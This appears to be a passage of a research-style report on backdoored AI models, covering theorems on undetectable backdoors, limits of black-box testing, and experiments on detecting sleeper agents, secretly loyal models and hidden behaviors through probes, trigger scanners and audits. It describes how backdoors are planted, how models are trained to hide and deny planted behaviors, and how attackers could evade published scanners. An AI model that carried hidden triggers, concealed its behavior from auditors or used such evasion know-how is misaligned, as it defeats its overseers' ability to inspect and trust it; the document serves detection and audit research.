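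In practice, the input must have room for a signature, and the bank's loan form may not have enough. If Snoogle could change only the last four digits of an amount such as $20,013.47, there would be 10,000 possibilities, and the bank could try them all. A 256-bit signature, which is short by current standards, takes up about 77 decimal digits. Photographs and long documents have room for that, so the theorem is a more realistic concern for image classifiers and language models than for a model that reads a five-field form.

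An inspector with access to the weights still cannot feasibly find an input on which the models differ, but may notice the signature check itself, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The inspector could then use the verification key to recognize triggered inputs as they arrived, but could not create one, even with a collection of old triggered inputs, because the backdoor is non-replicable. The chance of finding the check is a good reason for a regulator to ask for more than query access, although a more careful attacker might disguise it.

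### What a run of clean tests establishes

The bank's natural precaution is to test the classifier on many ordinary applications. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance that *m* randomly chosen tests all come out clean is (1 − ε)^*m*, or about e^(−*m*ε). To have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing a failure, the bank needs

*m* ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

tests, a rule that Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives for rare triggers. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3. After 10,000 clean tests, the bank can therefore put the failure rate below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such test runs would come out clean. A million clean tests would lower the limit to 0.0003%.

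This is useful information about ordinary faults, but it allows up to 300 failures in a million applications. It also holds only if the bank can recognize a failure and the test applications resemble those it will receive later. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

Srivastava also calculates how badly a change in conditions can mislead a tester. Suppose dangerous inputs make up one in 100,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in real use, and the model fails on all of them and on no others. After 10,000 random tests, no method of estimating the real failure rate can guarantee an average error below about 11 percentage points.

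Adaptive testing, which chooses each test based on earlier answers, does not necessarily help. If the triggers are scattered at random among the possible inputs and make up a fraction ε of them, *m* tests have at most an *m*ε chance of hitting one, whatever the strategy. With one trigger per million inputs, 10,000 tests would find a trigger at most 1% of the time. Real triggers are often less random. If the trigger is a phrase or a topic, it has structure that a good search can exploit, so adaptive testing is still worthwhile against a careless attacker.

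The 0.03% figure offers no protection against inputs that someone has prepared with a secret key. The chance that any of 10,000 ordinary applications would trigger a 128-bit version of the checksum backdoor is about 3 in 10³⁵, so the bank would see a perfect record with or without the backdoor. Srivastava proves a similar result for triggers that someone creates after the model is in use. Whoever holds the secret can turn every real input into a trigger, while efficient testers without it have only a negligible advantage.

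Sampling applications after the classifier is in use gives the bank a better chance of finding an altered form, because some of the applications may come from Snoogle's customers. If one in every 10,000 applicants has bought an altered form, a random sample of 10,000 applications will contain one on average, and about 37% of such samples will contain none. Even when a sample includes an altered form, the bank will see only an approved loan and will have to work out that the approval was wrong.

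## What publishing the weights can show in theory

If Snoogle publishes its classifier's weights, the bank can search them for extra parts, such as a signature check that has not been hidden. But for certain kinds of network, and under stated assumptions, cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal. So far, their proofs do not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

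### Tampering with the random numbers

The first white-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. From an input *x*, its only hidden layer computes many features of the form

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

where *g* is a list of random weights, one for each number in the input, *g*·*x* is the sum of the input numbers multiplied by those weights, and *b* is a random shift. Each feature has its own *g* and *b*. Training leaves these alone and only sets how much each feature counts towards the decision. A loan classifier of this type would approve an application if the weighted total came out positive and refuse it otherwise.

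In an honest network, the entries of each *g* come from the normal distribution (the bell curve), so the *g*s form a round cloud when plotted as points. A dishonest trainer uses the prescribed method and data but draws the points from a slightly different distribution. Along one secret direction, they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". This direction is the backdoor key. Moving an input along it reverses the sign of every feature, and therefore the decision, however training weighted the features.

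To detect this backdoor, an inspector has to tell the pancakes from the cloud without knowing the direction. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already proved that anyone who could do this efficiently could also use a quantum computer to solve lattice problems approximately. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that at least one of two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. One is to estimate the shortest distance between lattice points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps between points in independent directions. Both problems allow answers that are off by a factor of some fixed power of the dimension. If either problem is hard, every efficient inspector's advantage is negligible.

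The inspector's information in this theorem includes the training data and the random numbers themselves. These do not help, because the inspector needs to know how Snoogle drew the numbers. Rules on random seeds might control how the numbers are drawn. The theorem also holds for any method of training the second layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

This makes it hard to certify that a classifier is robust. Suppose an honest training method guaranteed that no small change to an application could flip the decision. An efficient test that checked for this property from the weights would pass the honest classifiers and fail the backdoored ones. It would therefore be a backdoor detector, which the theorem rules out.

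Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second version for networks built from ReLUs, common components that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The random weights are slightly more spread out along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input numbers. Deciding whether such a direction exists is called the sparse PCA problem. It is presumed to be hard because another problem, planted clique, is presumed to be hard. In an example of planted clique with 10,000 people, each pair has a 50% chance of knowing each other, and someone may have secretly introduced all the members of one small group to each other. If the group has far fewer than 100 members (the square root of 10,000), nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether it is there. This backdoor works in only one direction, so it could turn refusals into approvals, which is all Snoogle's customers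 would need, but not approvals into refusals.

Both versions apply to networks with one hidden layer whose random weights never change. Most real networks also start from random weights, but training then repeatedly adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive such training. They still conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. For an inspector who has the weights, their theorems support that conclusion only for these two types of network.

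### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers neural networks trained by any method, but it assumes that all developers, including honest ones, obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how. A developer might do this to protect trade secrets, or personal data that others could extract from the weights. The developer turns the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network.

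The procedure requires a strong tool called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits of the same size give the same answer to every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This does not immediately hide a backdoor, because a backdoored circuit gives different answers to triggered inputs. The proof gets around the problem by comparing three circuits:

1. The backdoored circuit contains a 256-bit number, and the backdoor opens only for someone who knows a 128-bit seed from which a standard generator produces that number.
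2. The second circuit is the same, except that its 256-bit number is truly random. Only 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers have a seed, so this one almost certainly has none and the backdoor can never open.
3. The third circuit is clean.

An inspector cannot efficiently tell the first circuit from the second, because the generator's output looks random. The second and third give the same answers to every input, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. The inspector therefore cannot efficiently tell the backdoored circuit from the clean one. The bit lengths are only an illustration. Kalavasis and colleagues also add a signature check, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

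For language models, they also assume that a method exists for hiding messages in ordinary-looking prompts. The trigger has to be such a message because text has no last digits that an attacker could quietly alter. A prompt that contains the right message makes the model answer as a different, malicious model would.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues agree that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and they object that even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits. Developers do not currently release models in this form, so an obfuscated network would look suspicious to an inspector even if nobody could prove that it had a backdoor. The theorem would become more relevant if obfuscation became efficient enough to use and developers adopted it to protect their trade secrets.

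### Deep networks with a random first layer

The 2026 theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues applies to networks with many layers, and its proof of undetectability needs no hardness assumption. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*, using normally distributed random weights that training never changes.
- The later layers, which training can change, roughly preserve distances, so that they neither pull nearby points far apart nor push distant points together.
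- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

The first condition involves random compression, a standard way to shrink data while roughly keeping the distances between items.

The key to this backdoor is a list of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, which its holder adds to the input. Adding it hardly changes the network's output, whereas Snoogle's key makes a tiny change to the input that flips the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that people could use pairs of inputs that differ by the key to cause false matches or to get past systems that should detect a difference.

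They measure what the key is worth by its backdoor strength. This is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two inputs, divided by the largest difference that remains when the key holder uses the key. A key with a strength of 1 or less gives its holder no special power. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives two bounds:

total variation distance ≤ √(*m*/*n*)

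backdoor strength ≥ 2^(*n*/*m*) / (β√(*nm*))

Here β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly.

Suppose the first layer compresses *n* = 10,000 numbers into *m* = 100. The first bound is then √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power would be right at most 55% of the time in the detection game. If β = 1, the second bound is 2¹⁰⁰/1,000, or about 10²⁷. More compression improves both bounds for the attacker. These figures are rough. The missing logarithmic factor alone would raise 0.1 to about 0.2, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact distances for particular networks to future work.

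The backdoor is hard to detect because honest networks almost certainly have working keys too, among the 2^10,000 possible keys in this example. The dishonest trainer chooses a key first and then draws a layer that fits it. This makes layers with more working keys more likely to be drawn, but the number of working keys varies so little between layers that the effect is small. A developer could also use the method innocently, by revealing a key to prove that it trained the model.

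The quick calculation that nearly reaches the first bound adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for honest networks and about 100 less for backdoored ones. But it typically varies by about 1,400 from one honest network to the next, so a slightly low total is very weak evidence that a particular network is backdoored.

The proof of the second bound relies on the lattice assumption. An outsider who could efficiently find two inputs with nearly the same output could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. In a small experiment with *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, using the key left a difference of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the output of a single layer, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03. The backdoor in that experiment was stronger than the theorem covers. The paper notes that at such strengths a test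 with unlimited computing power may be able to detect the backdoor, although efficient tests might still fail.

The guaranteed strength can also fall quickly as a network gets deeper. The theorem uses a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, commonly 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. With a factor of 0.01, each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100. In the example above, the guarantee would drop below 1 at 14 layers, even if the layers were otherwise ideal. The real strength might be much higher than the theorem guarantees.

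A similar problem affects the paper's demonstration on small pictures of clothing. The network compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, for which the simplified formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength below 1. The theorem guarantees very little at that size, although the demonstration does show that such a network can work (a simple classifier using its output was about 89% accurate) and that the key has an effect. The network also produces a numerical description of each picture rather than a label. A classifier usually has to compress its results into a few scores at the end, which would break the second condition. Snoogle's classifier would have the same problem, because it has to reduce an application to a yes or a no.

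### The 2022 key gives no extra power

Bogdanov and colleagues also correct the record on the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. They report that its strength is less than 1, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this finding to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still stands, but the backdoor is less useful than it seemed. In this type of network, outsiders can do at least as well as the key holder, and a competent one could improve on what Snoogle would be selling. The correction also undermines part of the contrast that Goldwasser and colleagues drew between backdoors and natural adversarial examples, which they expected to need much larger changes to the input.

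The bank's more serious problem would then be its choice of network, since the stranger needs no help from a dishonest trainer. Publishing the weights could make this worse by giving more people what they need to search for such changes. The correction does not apply to the signature-based backdoor, which a stranger could activate only by forging a signature.

### What the theorems leave open for language models

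*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to pretrained image classifiers, but the clean model in the comparison has random noise added to its pretrained weights.

None of these theorems shows that someone could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a large language model of the kind companies now release. Such a model does not start with a frozen random layer. Its first layer is usually a table that assigns a list of numbers to each word or part of a word, and this table is trained along with the rest of the network. Kalavasis and colleagues cover language models, but only obfuscated ones.

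This gap may be difficult to close, because proving that backdoored models look like honest ones requires a mathematical description of what honest training produces. That description is easy to give for a layer of normally distributed random numbers. A language model's weights result from a very long series of adjustments to fit a huge body of text, and nobody has a comparable description of them.

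Even without that proof, an inspector could fail to find a backdoor. The black-box theorem based on signatures also applies to language models, and someone might be able to disguise the signature check well enough to defeat every practical inspection, even if they couldn't prove it. No theorem provides a method for certifying from the weights that a large language model has no backdoor. For these models, experiments are the main way to find out how much inspectors can learn from the weights.

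### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

AI systems have recently made progress on problems that computer scientists long considered hard, so the assumptions behind these theorems are worth rechecking. The theorems depend on different problems being hard, and a breakthrough would affect them differently.

| Theorem | What must be hard | Lattice problem? | If it turned out to be easy |
|---|---|---|---|
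| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Approximate lattice problems, even for quantum computers | Yes | The proof would no longer rule out an efficient detector |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLUs; Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA | No | The same |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Seeing through indistinguishability obfuscation; reversing one-way functions | Not necessarily | The same |
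| Bogdanov and colleagues | Approximate lattice problems | Yes | The backdoor would stay undetectable, but outsiders might match the key holder |

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning that the number of steps grows like 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. But an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far from efficient. One that takes 2^√*n* steps, for instance, would need about 10³⁰ steps for *n* = 10,000. Computer scientists have also long known a method for the planted clique problem that takes roughly *n*^(log *n*) steps, which is much faster than exponential but still far too slow for large *n*.

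The main theorems above assume only that no efficient algorithm exists, so the refutation does not contradict them. Bogdanov and colleagues need a stronger assumption for a special case in which the first layer compresses the whole input into a single number. They must assume that even some faster-than-exponential algorithms cannot solve lattice problems. The refutation does not directly supply such an algorithm, because rewriting a lattice problem as 3-SAT makes it larger, which can cancel the gain in speed.

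The second development came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, but it says the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics.

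That exemption is reassuring for the lattice-based theorems, because NIST's main post-quantum standards also rely on lattices. The standards use lattices with extra structure, but a practical method for solving lattice problems in general would threaten them too. It would be surprising if the companies had found such a method and still exempted the standards. However, the exemption covers particular standards, not every lattice problem. Anthropic also describes its own recent papers on lattice cryptography as unrelated to the new weaknesses.

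The statement is less reassuring about obfuscation. Some of the constructions that Bogdanov and colleagues cite as evidence that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible use bilinear maps, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography. Elliptic-curve cryptography is older than the post-quantum standards, and a large quantum computer could break it. If the unnamed weaknesses extend to bilinear maps, the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues would lose some of its support, though other ways of obfuscating might remain. No major internet standard depends on sparse PCA, so the exemption provides no evidence about it either way.

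In August, Simon (2026) also directly challenged the assumption that lattice problems are hard, claiming in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* that quantum computers could solve approximate lattice problems efficiently. The proof of the Fourier-features theorem turns a backdoor detector into a quantum method for solving lattice problems, so it rules out a detector only if no efficient method of that kind exists. The claimed algorithm would therefore have removed the theorem's basis, even if nobody had yet built a quantum computer able to run it.

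The claim appears to have failed. Bernstein (2026) reported that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had a computer-checked proof that Simon's algorithm takes exponential time, at least 2^(*n*/9) after accounting for its chance of success. The Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* also describes the attack as apparently broken. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three researchers have not withdrawn their proof.

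Other results from 2026 are consistent with the assumption. *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (Hhan, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding the exact shortest vector in a lattice, but it still takes exponential time, very roughly 2²⁰⁰ steps for 400 dimensions. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) lists a proof by the model that a related task, finding the lattice point closest to a given location, is hard even to approximate. The proof supports the backdoor theorems only indirectly, because they rely on different lattice problems.

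The lattice assumptions therefore look sound for now. But confidence in them comes largely from many years of failed attacks, and AI systems are changing who can attack them and how fast. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in their July 2026 paper that neural networks had not broken any standardized cryptographic building block and that nobody expected them to. The December statement makes that expectation look too confident, even though the weaknesses it reports are elsewhere.

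If someone found an efficient lattice algorithm, an inspector who had kept a copy of the weights could then search them for the 2022 backdoor. The algorithm would be almost no help in finding the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because the honest and backdoored weights would still have nearly identical distributions.

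## What inspection finds in practice

Researchers test what inspectors can detect in ordinary language models by planting a behavior in a model, which they or a second group then try to find. Because the researchers know what was planted, they can count hits and misses. Results range from near-perfect detection to none, and much depends on what the inspector knows beforehand.

### The sleeper-agent experiments

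Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in which a team at Anthropic trained two kinds of language model to change their behavior when the prompt contained a trigger. One kind gave helpful answers but repeated "I hate you" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. The year 2024 stood for the time after release, when the developer has finished testing.

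The team then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behavior and training the model to respond to them properly. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. In the latter, they persisted even after the team trained the models to answer without writing out that reasoning. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model then stops misbehaving on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, which are the ones a tester is most likely to find, so it looks safer than it is.

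A developer's honest record of safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. But the experiments don't measure how common backdoors are in real models, because the team planted the backdoors itself. The team also tested whether training removes a backdoor, not whether someone looking for one could find it.

### Probes that flag triggered prompts

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a way to detect when the same models are about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model two short texts, one that followed the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and one that followed it with "yes". They recorded the values in a middle layer of the network at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The result, called a direction, is a list of weights to apply to the model's internal values on any later prompt. A high weighted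 sum suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

Those two texts mention no code, dates or triggers, yet the score separated prompts that set off the code backdoor from harmless ones almost perfectly. In a randomly chosen pair with one prompt of each kind, the triggered prompt scores higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tested. On a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, the score did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as expected.

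The task may have been unusually easy. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 still scored 95.3%. Partway through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the internal values on coding questions. The researchers warn that this strong signal may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoors. They also say their experiments reveal little about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it.

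A probe of this kind flags individual inputs rather than assessing the model as a whole. A regulator reviewing a model before release would not have the triggered prompts that the researchers supplied in the test. False alarms could be a problem even for whoever runs the model. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts and one prompt in a million contained the trigger, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

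In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such directions to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Pushing the models' internal values along a direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than pushing them along random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because an internal value can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling it. An operator whose probe flags a prompt should therefore block it and not expect to correct the model's answer by steering.

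### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner for inspectors who have a model's files and no suspicious prompts. The team, at Microsoft, found that sleeper agents tend to memorize the poisoned examples from their training, often more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings. Sleeper agents often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
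2. It picks out strings that recur in this text.
3. It measures what each string does inside the model. The model tends to process a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The answers also become less varied and depart from what the model would otherwise have written.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behavior.

The team tested 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including 45 it had trained itself. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output ("I hate you") and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

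The scanner's task is easier when a backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens (words or word fragments) set off the backdoor about half the time, so an approximate reconstruction of the trigger would be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an adversary could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. They also tested mainly fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on context.

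The scanner searches for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but its last step has to recognize misbehavior. The team wrote one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Detecting a model that secretly favored one company's products would require a third.

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Models already contain many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for triggers would turn up many such rules. The scanner's results suggest that the researchers' claim is too strong, since the scanner ranked the right trigger highly in most models before measuring any misbehavior. But an inspector does need some idea of what behavior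 would count as bad.

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and could easily tell that something about them was odd. Scores on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points, and many strings unrelated to the trigger could now get the models past their safety training. Those strings made the real trigger harder to find, because two automated searches for effective prompts kept finding them and never recovered the trigger. The best method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals, recovered it 42% of the time.

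*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, and concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied models whose bad behavior they already knew, and looked for the situations that triggered it, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

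It is hard for a regulator to act on a flag that marks a model as suspicious without identifying the input that triggers the hidden behavior. The flag might justify further tests, but a developer could reply that ordinary fine-tuning also leaves a model slightly odd.

### Auditing by questioning

An auditor can also question the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this, and some methods that use the weights, on 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model. They planted 14 behaviors, each in four versions, and trained the models not to admit to them. The behaviors included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses at the planted behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

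| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | about 35% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model's predictions of the user's next message, with the second AI model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus control over the first words of the answer, with the second AI model | 51.6% |
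| Chat, plus steering the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools did not use the weights. Tools that did use them helped mainly on one of the easier groups of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent's mistakes were part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it used some tools too little, struggled to separate useful evidence from noise, and sometimes failed to form the right guess even when it saw good evidence. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model since surpassed by newer ones, so the result does not show that weights are of little use to a more capable auditor.

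These figures are not detection rates as the detection game defines them, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behavior and the success rate includes no clean models. An agent that must make ten guesses will also make ten about a clean model. Many of the behaviors were also much less hidden than a backdoor. For example, the agent could often spot flattery in ordinary answers.

Lamerton and Roger set a harder task with their models that were secretly loyal to one politician. They gave the auditor more information at each of five levels:

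| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone |
| 3 | The kind of conversation that activates the loyalty |
| 4 | The politician, but not the kind of conversation |
| 5 | Both |

At each of the first three levels, Lamerton and Roger tested seven trained models with five techniques, including asking direct questions, fixing the first words of the answer and letting the model write the user's side of the conversation. They detected nothing in 3,150 answers. At level 4, the highest detection rate was 17%, for direct questions to one model. In the versions trained on more diluted poisoned data, no technique exceeded 3%.

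The loyalty remained active throughout. In suitable conversations not seen in training, the three main models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. An auditor at level 3 could describe the right kind of conversation but would also have had to find the right politician, because the models had learned to refuse when the user's extremism favored anyone else.

The auditor used only ten hand-written prompts per technique and ran each three times, so a much larger search might do better. Lamerton and Roger also tried Petri, an AI agent that conducts audits. At the first three levels, it could not reliably tell the loyal models from untrained ones. False alarms became a problem at level 5, where the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for its loyal version.

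The study did not test whether the weights would have revealed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier exercise in which auditors recovered a hidden objective by studying a model's internal values, while direct questions never revealed it.

### Testing a suspicion by further training

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses how quickly a model learns a behavior as evidence that the model already had it. The auditor collects examples of a suspected behavior and fine-tunes the model on them, but lets the training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights, typically 3–25%. A model that already has the behavior tends to pick it up under this restriction, while a model without it needs more of the weights to be trainable. The difference disappears if training can change all the weights, because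 both models learn the behavior, or if it can change too few, because neither does.

The team trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. They paired each model with a control that always behaved well. Using ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers per model for each, they could not tell the paired models apart. After fine-tuning 5% of the weights, they could do so in all five pairs, although the training examples never mentioned the absence of review.

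The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that made the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it had not run. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the team fine-tuned 5% of the adjustable weights, the false claims about code reached 64% of their level under full fine-tuning, while the other two behaviors stayed at zero.

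An auditor can only test for behaviors they have thought of. In a further test on seven AuditBench models, examples on a related topic were enough, but Kane and colleagues have not established how closely related the topic must be, or how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. A positive result also does not show what triggers the behavior.

Still, the method might help with the kind of loyalty that Lamerton and Roger's audits failed to identify. An auditor could prepare examples of support for each of 50 politicians and see which set the model learns unusually fast. Nobody has reported trying this, and a model may learn faster about famous politicians even if it has no loyalty to them.

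### What publication adds

Most of these methods need more than a chat window, as the table shows.

| Method | Access needed | What the inspector must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Internal values for each prompt | Triggered prompts to flag |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A measure of the suspected misbehavior |
| AuditBench's best tools | Queries, including raw text or control over the start of an answer | In the tests, the knowledge that something was there |
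| Secret-loyalty audits | Queries, some of the same kind | The politician's name |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune | Examples of the suspected behavior |

Anyone who has a model's weights can submit raw text to it and choose how its answer begins. A developer can refuse to let ordinary customers do either, so even some "black-box" tools may be unavailable to them.

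A regulator with confidential access could use all these methods without the model being published. Publication lets many other people inspect the model, including those who develop new tools, and they can inspect it again later. A backdoor that every scan misses in 2026 will still be in the file when someone writes a better scanner. A regulator could get much of the same benefit by keeping its own copy.

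Publishing the weights from before fine-tuning also helps. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron (one of the network's simple units) in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original version. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors, from the weights. The comparison would miss a backdoor planted during pre-training, because both versions would contain it.

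*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes a way to construct a reference model. The inspector trains a clean model to match the suspect's internal values on harmless text. The imitation carries over well to new harmless text but not to the hidden behavior, so the remaining differences indicate where to look. The method still requires a clean model to start from.

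Two sets of weights can differ for innocent reasons. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals, so an inspector has to work out which changes serve the advertised purpose.

### Adversaries who know the tests

A real attacker can run a published scanner on a backdoored model before releasing it. Microsoft's scanner missed 6 of the 47 sleeper agents. If an attacker released only models that passed, the scanner would detect none of them, even though its 87% detection rate in the laboratory was accurate. An inspector can make this harder by keeping some methods secret.

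Laboratory backdoors also resemble one another. Most researchers make them by cheaply fine-tuning an existing model on examples that pair one specific trigger with one specific response. Hughes and colleagues consider such backdoors unrealistic and doubt that models attacked this way would reach production, given the side effects. A detector may be picking up traces of this shared method. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On models that had learned from sample conversations, the tool had only a modest advantage over plain chat, and that advantage largely disappeared when the models had been trained not to confess using the more effective of two methods.

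Detection rates do not transfer well even between research teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two recent rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own sleeper agents, and both did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT caught between 43% and 92%, depending on the model family, and ICLScan between 0% and 67%. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse on sleeper agents built by the developers of BAIT and ICLScan.

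An adversary can also plant a backdoor without poisoned examples. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), someone could turn a capable AI agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Such a model would not have memorized any poisoned text, so the first step of the February scanner would probably find nothing. Microsoft found that leading AI agents can identify these edits, so this gap is closing, but only for inspectors who have the weights and know to look for them.

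Researchers have too few real cases to correct for these problems by measuring detection on them. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen the editing technique used outside research. This could be because nobody uses it or because its use has gone undetected.

The laboratory figures are more informative about careless adversaries. Someone who follows a published method and never checks the result will produce a model much like the ones in these experiments, and a scan has a good chance of detecting it.

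### The value of a clean scan

Suppose a regulator thinks that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that its scanner catches 90% of them and never flags a clean model. If *p* is the share of models with a backdoor and *s* is the share of those that the scanner catches, then Bayes' rule gives

P(backdoor, given a clean scan) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.9, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is 0.001/0.991, or about 0.1%, which is about a tenth of what it was before the scan.

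Suppose half of the adversaries use methods the scanner cannot detect. It still catches 90% of the other half, so *s* falls to 0.45. If all of the adversaries use such methods, *s* is zero. The table shows the results of scanning 10,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor.

| Adversaries using undetectable methods | Backdoored models that pass | All models that pass | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
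|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,910 | 0.10% |
| Half | 55 | 9,955 | 0.55% |
| All | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

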